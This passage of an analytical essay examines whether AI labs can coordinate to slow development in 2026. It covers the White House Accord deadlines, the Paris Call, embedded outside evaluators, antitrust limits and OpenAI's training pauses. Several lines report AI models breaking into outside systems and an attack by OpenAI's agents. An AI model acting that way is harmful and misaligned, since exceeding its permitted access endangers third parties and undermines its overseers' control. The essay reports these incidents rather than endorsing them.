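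The Accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December after meeting with the companies. By 31 December, each company is to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and must announce a timetable for its technical controls. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee is looser, since companies only "will aim to" hold a meeting by that date.

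Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract before the auditor has examined anything. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so a lab that worries about falling behind can choose easy ones.

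Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings to each other about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

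Labs have gone furthest with embedded evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

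The table shows what each step requires and whether it slows the development of models.

| Step | What it requires | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | Nothing; Anthropic chose to limit access | None |
| OpenAI's August pause | Nothing; OpenAI chose to stop some training | About two weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Nothing; OpenAI chose to stop its most advanced training | 11 days |
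| Pacing letter | Nothing; it asks the US government to act | None |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, auditors and board oversight, all voluntary | None |
| Paris Call | Outside testing where appropriate, and incident alerts | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for outsiders under an agreement with each lab | None |

Evaluators could still make a later speed limit possible, because pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on how soon a lab learns of a rival's breach. The current agreements let evaluators publish redacted reports, but they do not require anyone to tell OpenAI or Anthropic how far the other has got.

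### Could labs legally agree to slow down?

In the United States, an agreement between labs to limit their progress could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually rule the deal illegal without asking whether it had good effects. Courts might see an agreement to train weaker models, or release them later, as such a deal.

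In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled and promised to stop. Unlike the carmakers, who slowed a technology that protected the public, labs that agreed to slow AI development would be slowing one that might endanger it, but good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that they had banned competitive bidding to keep buildings safe. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

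Antitrust law allows each lab to slow down on its own, and it allows labs to lobby together for a law that slows them all. Courts are more tolerant of common safety standards than of limits on output, so the Accord's regular meetings on best practices are probably lawful, as long as the companies do not use them to coordinate launch dates. The government can also approve voluntary agreements for national defence under the Defense Production Act, and this approval gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims.

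Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. This may help explain why everything the labs have done so far is either a decision by one company or a promise about safety procedures. It also means the absence of an agreement on speed is weak evidence that labs don't want one.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Some critics think pacing would mainly protect the leading companies. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could preserve incumbents' profits. Siegler mentions the same suspicion about the labs' own restraint in August, along with two less sinister explanations. The labs might have wanted to control their spending before listing their shares, or they might have run short of computing power.

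In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, so he would give governments more power over it. The critics who fear for new companies have a similar worry, but would rather governments kept out.

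Amodei's argument partly supports the critics. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That makes the plan easier for the leading labs to accept, but labs that are behind might reasonably ask why they should help preserve the leaders' advantage.

The form of a speed limit determines how much it protects the leader. Suppose the leader has an ECI of 174 and a follower has 166. If the law allows every lab to gain 10 points a year, the follower stays 8 points behind. If the law instead sets a ceiling that starts at 174 and rises by 10 points a year, a follower that gains 14 points a year catches up in two years. The ceiling limits the danger from the most capable model just as well, without locking in the companies' ranking.

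Audits and evaluators also cost a small lab more, relative to its income, than they cost a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. This excludes no lab now, because the Accord binds only companies that chose to sign it. It would matter if Congress made the same measures mandatory for every developer.

### A race on safety

Close competition may also lead labs to copy each other's precautions, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When a candidate who likes one of Anthropic's safety practices accepts a job there, Amodei asks them to mention the practice to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in it. He thinks this works best for a leading company, although leading also speeds up the whole field.

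Mowshowitz accepts that the effect is real but thinks the strategy's harms outweigh its benefits. He argues that by staying ahead, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate. He adds that a company in second place, or tied for first, could set the same example. Job candidates may also praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts talent.

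It is hard to tell how much this strategy contributed to the spread of embedded evaluators. OpenAI announced its agreements a month after Anthropic did, but both companies had already signed the Accord, which calls for independent evaluators, in September. OpenAI was also under pressure over its own incidents. Anthropic's example may still have influenced how much access OpenAI gave its evaluators.

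### Incidents, government and closeness

The timing suggests that safety incidents did more than closely matched capabilities to cause the labs' restraint in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were about as close on the ECI in August 2024 as in April 2026, yet none of them announced a pause in training in 2024. Google had dropped behind by the late summer of 2026, so the three labs were less evenly matched when OpenAI paused than they had been in spring. But by then, models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed four such cases, and Meta and OpenAI reported incidents of their own.

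The companies' explanations fit this order of events. OpenAI began its second pause because of something a model had done, and Amodei gave the attack by OpenAI's agents as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the incidents may have convinced labs that the hazard was higher than they had thought, which can make pacing possible where it had been hopeless. But a company has an obvious interest in presenting its restraint as a response to danger, whatever its other motives.

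Mythos Preview is a different case. Anthropic restricted it in April, before these incidents became public, because of its capabilities. Anthropic may have been well ahead of its rivals in hacking ability at the time. A lab with a private lead has room to delay a release, as in the theoretical models where a bigger lead allows more safety. This is a reason to doubt that a lab tied with its rivals would have been as patient.

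Government pressure explains the Accord better than it explains the pauses. The government had been taking a closer interest for months. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May to share early versions of their models with CAISI for testing before release. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The government kept the framework confidential, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked it to publish the text. Without the text, outsiders can't tell how hard the government was pressing the labs to hold models back.

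The pressure to sign the Accord was not pressure to slow down. Trump opposed new safety rules, called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". The text leaves room for later laws, so companies may have hoped to delay those laws by signing. Amodei, who wanted more, called the Accord only "a start". Companies also didn't need to be closely matched to sign it, since Nvidia mainly sells chips to the others and Meta was not among the top three labs.

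Being closely matched could still have affected how the labs responded to the incidents. Closely matched labs may find it easier to support the same proposal, as Altman and Amodei did. But being so close could equally have limited their restraint, because neither wanted to stop for long while the other continued. The record fits both explanations. It consists of a handful of decisions made within about eight months, nearly all by two companies, and all after the same rapid rise in hacking ability.

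The evidence is also skewed, because labs usually announce pauses, while the public learns of shortened tests or ignored warnings only through leaks. Labs may therefore have raced more in 2026 than is publicly known. They may also have kept some delays quiet for fear of alarming investors.

### Did OpenAI lose its place by pausing?

OpenAI did not visibly lose its place among the leading labs after either pause. It released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, about when the two-week pause was due to end, and that month Astra led the ECI and tied for first on the Artificial Analysis index. Five days after the second pause ended, OpenAI posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the ECI but was second on the Artificial Analysis index.

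The two pauses add up to about 25 days. At 14 ECI points a year, that is a loss of 1 point. At about 2.8 points a month, the rate of improvement from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, it is a little over 2 points. Both figures assume that OpenAI made no progress during the pauses, although the August one covered only some of its training. Either loss would be smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, and so too small to see in the rankings.

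OpenAI's experience is therefore evidence against the claim that a lab in a close race can't stop at all, but it provides little evidence about a pause long enough for major safety research. At the same two rates, a lab that stopped alone for six months would fall behind by 7 to 17 points. The widest gap between the three leading labs at any of the four dates compared earlier was 10 points, at the end of 2024.
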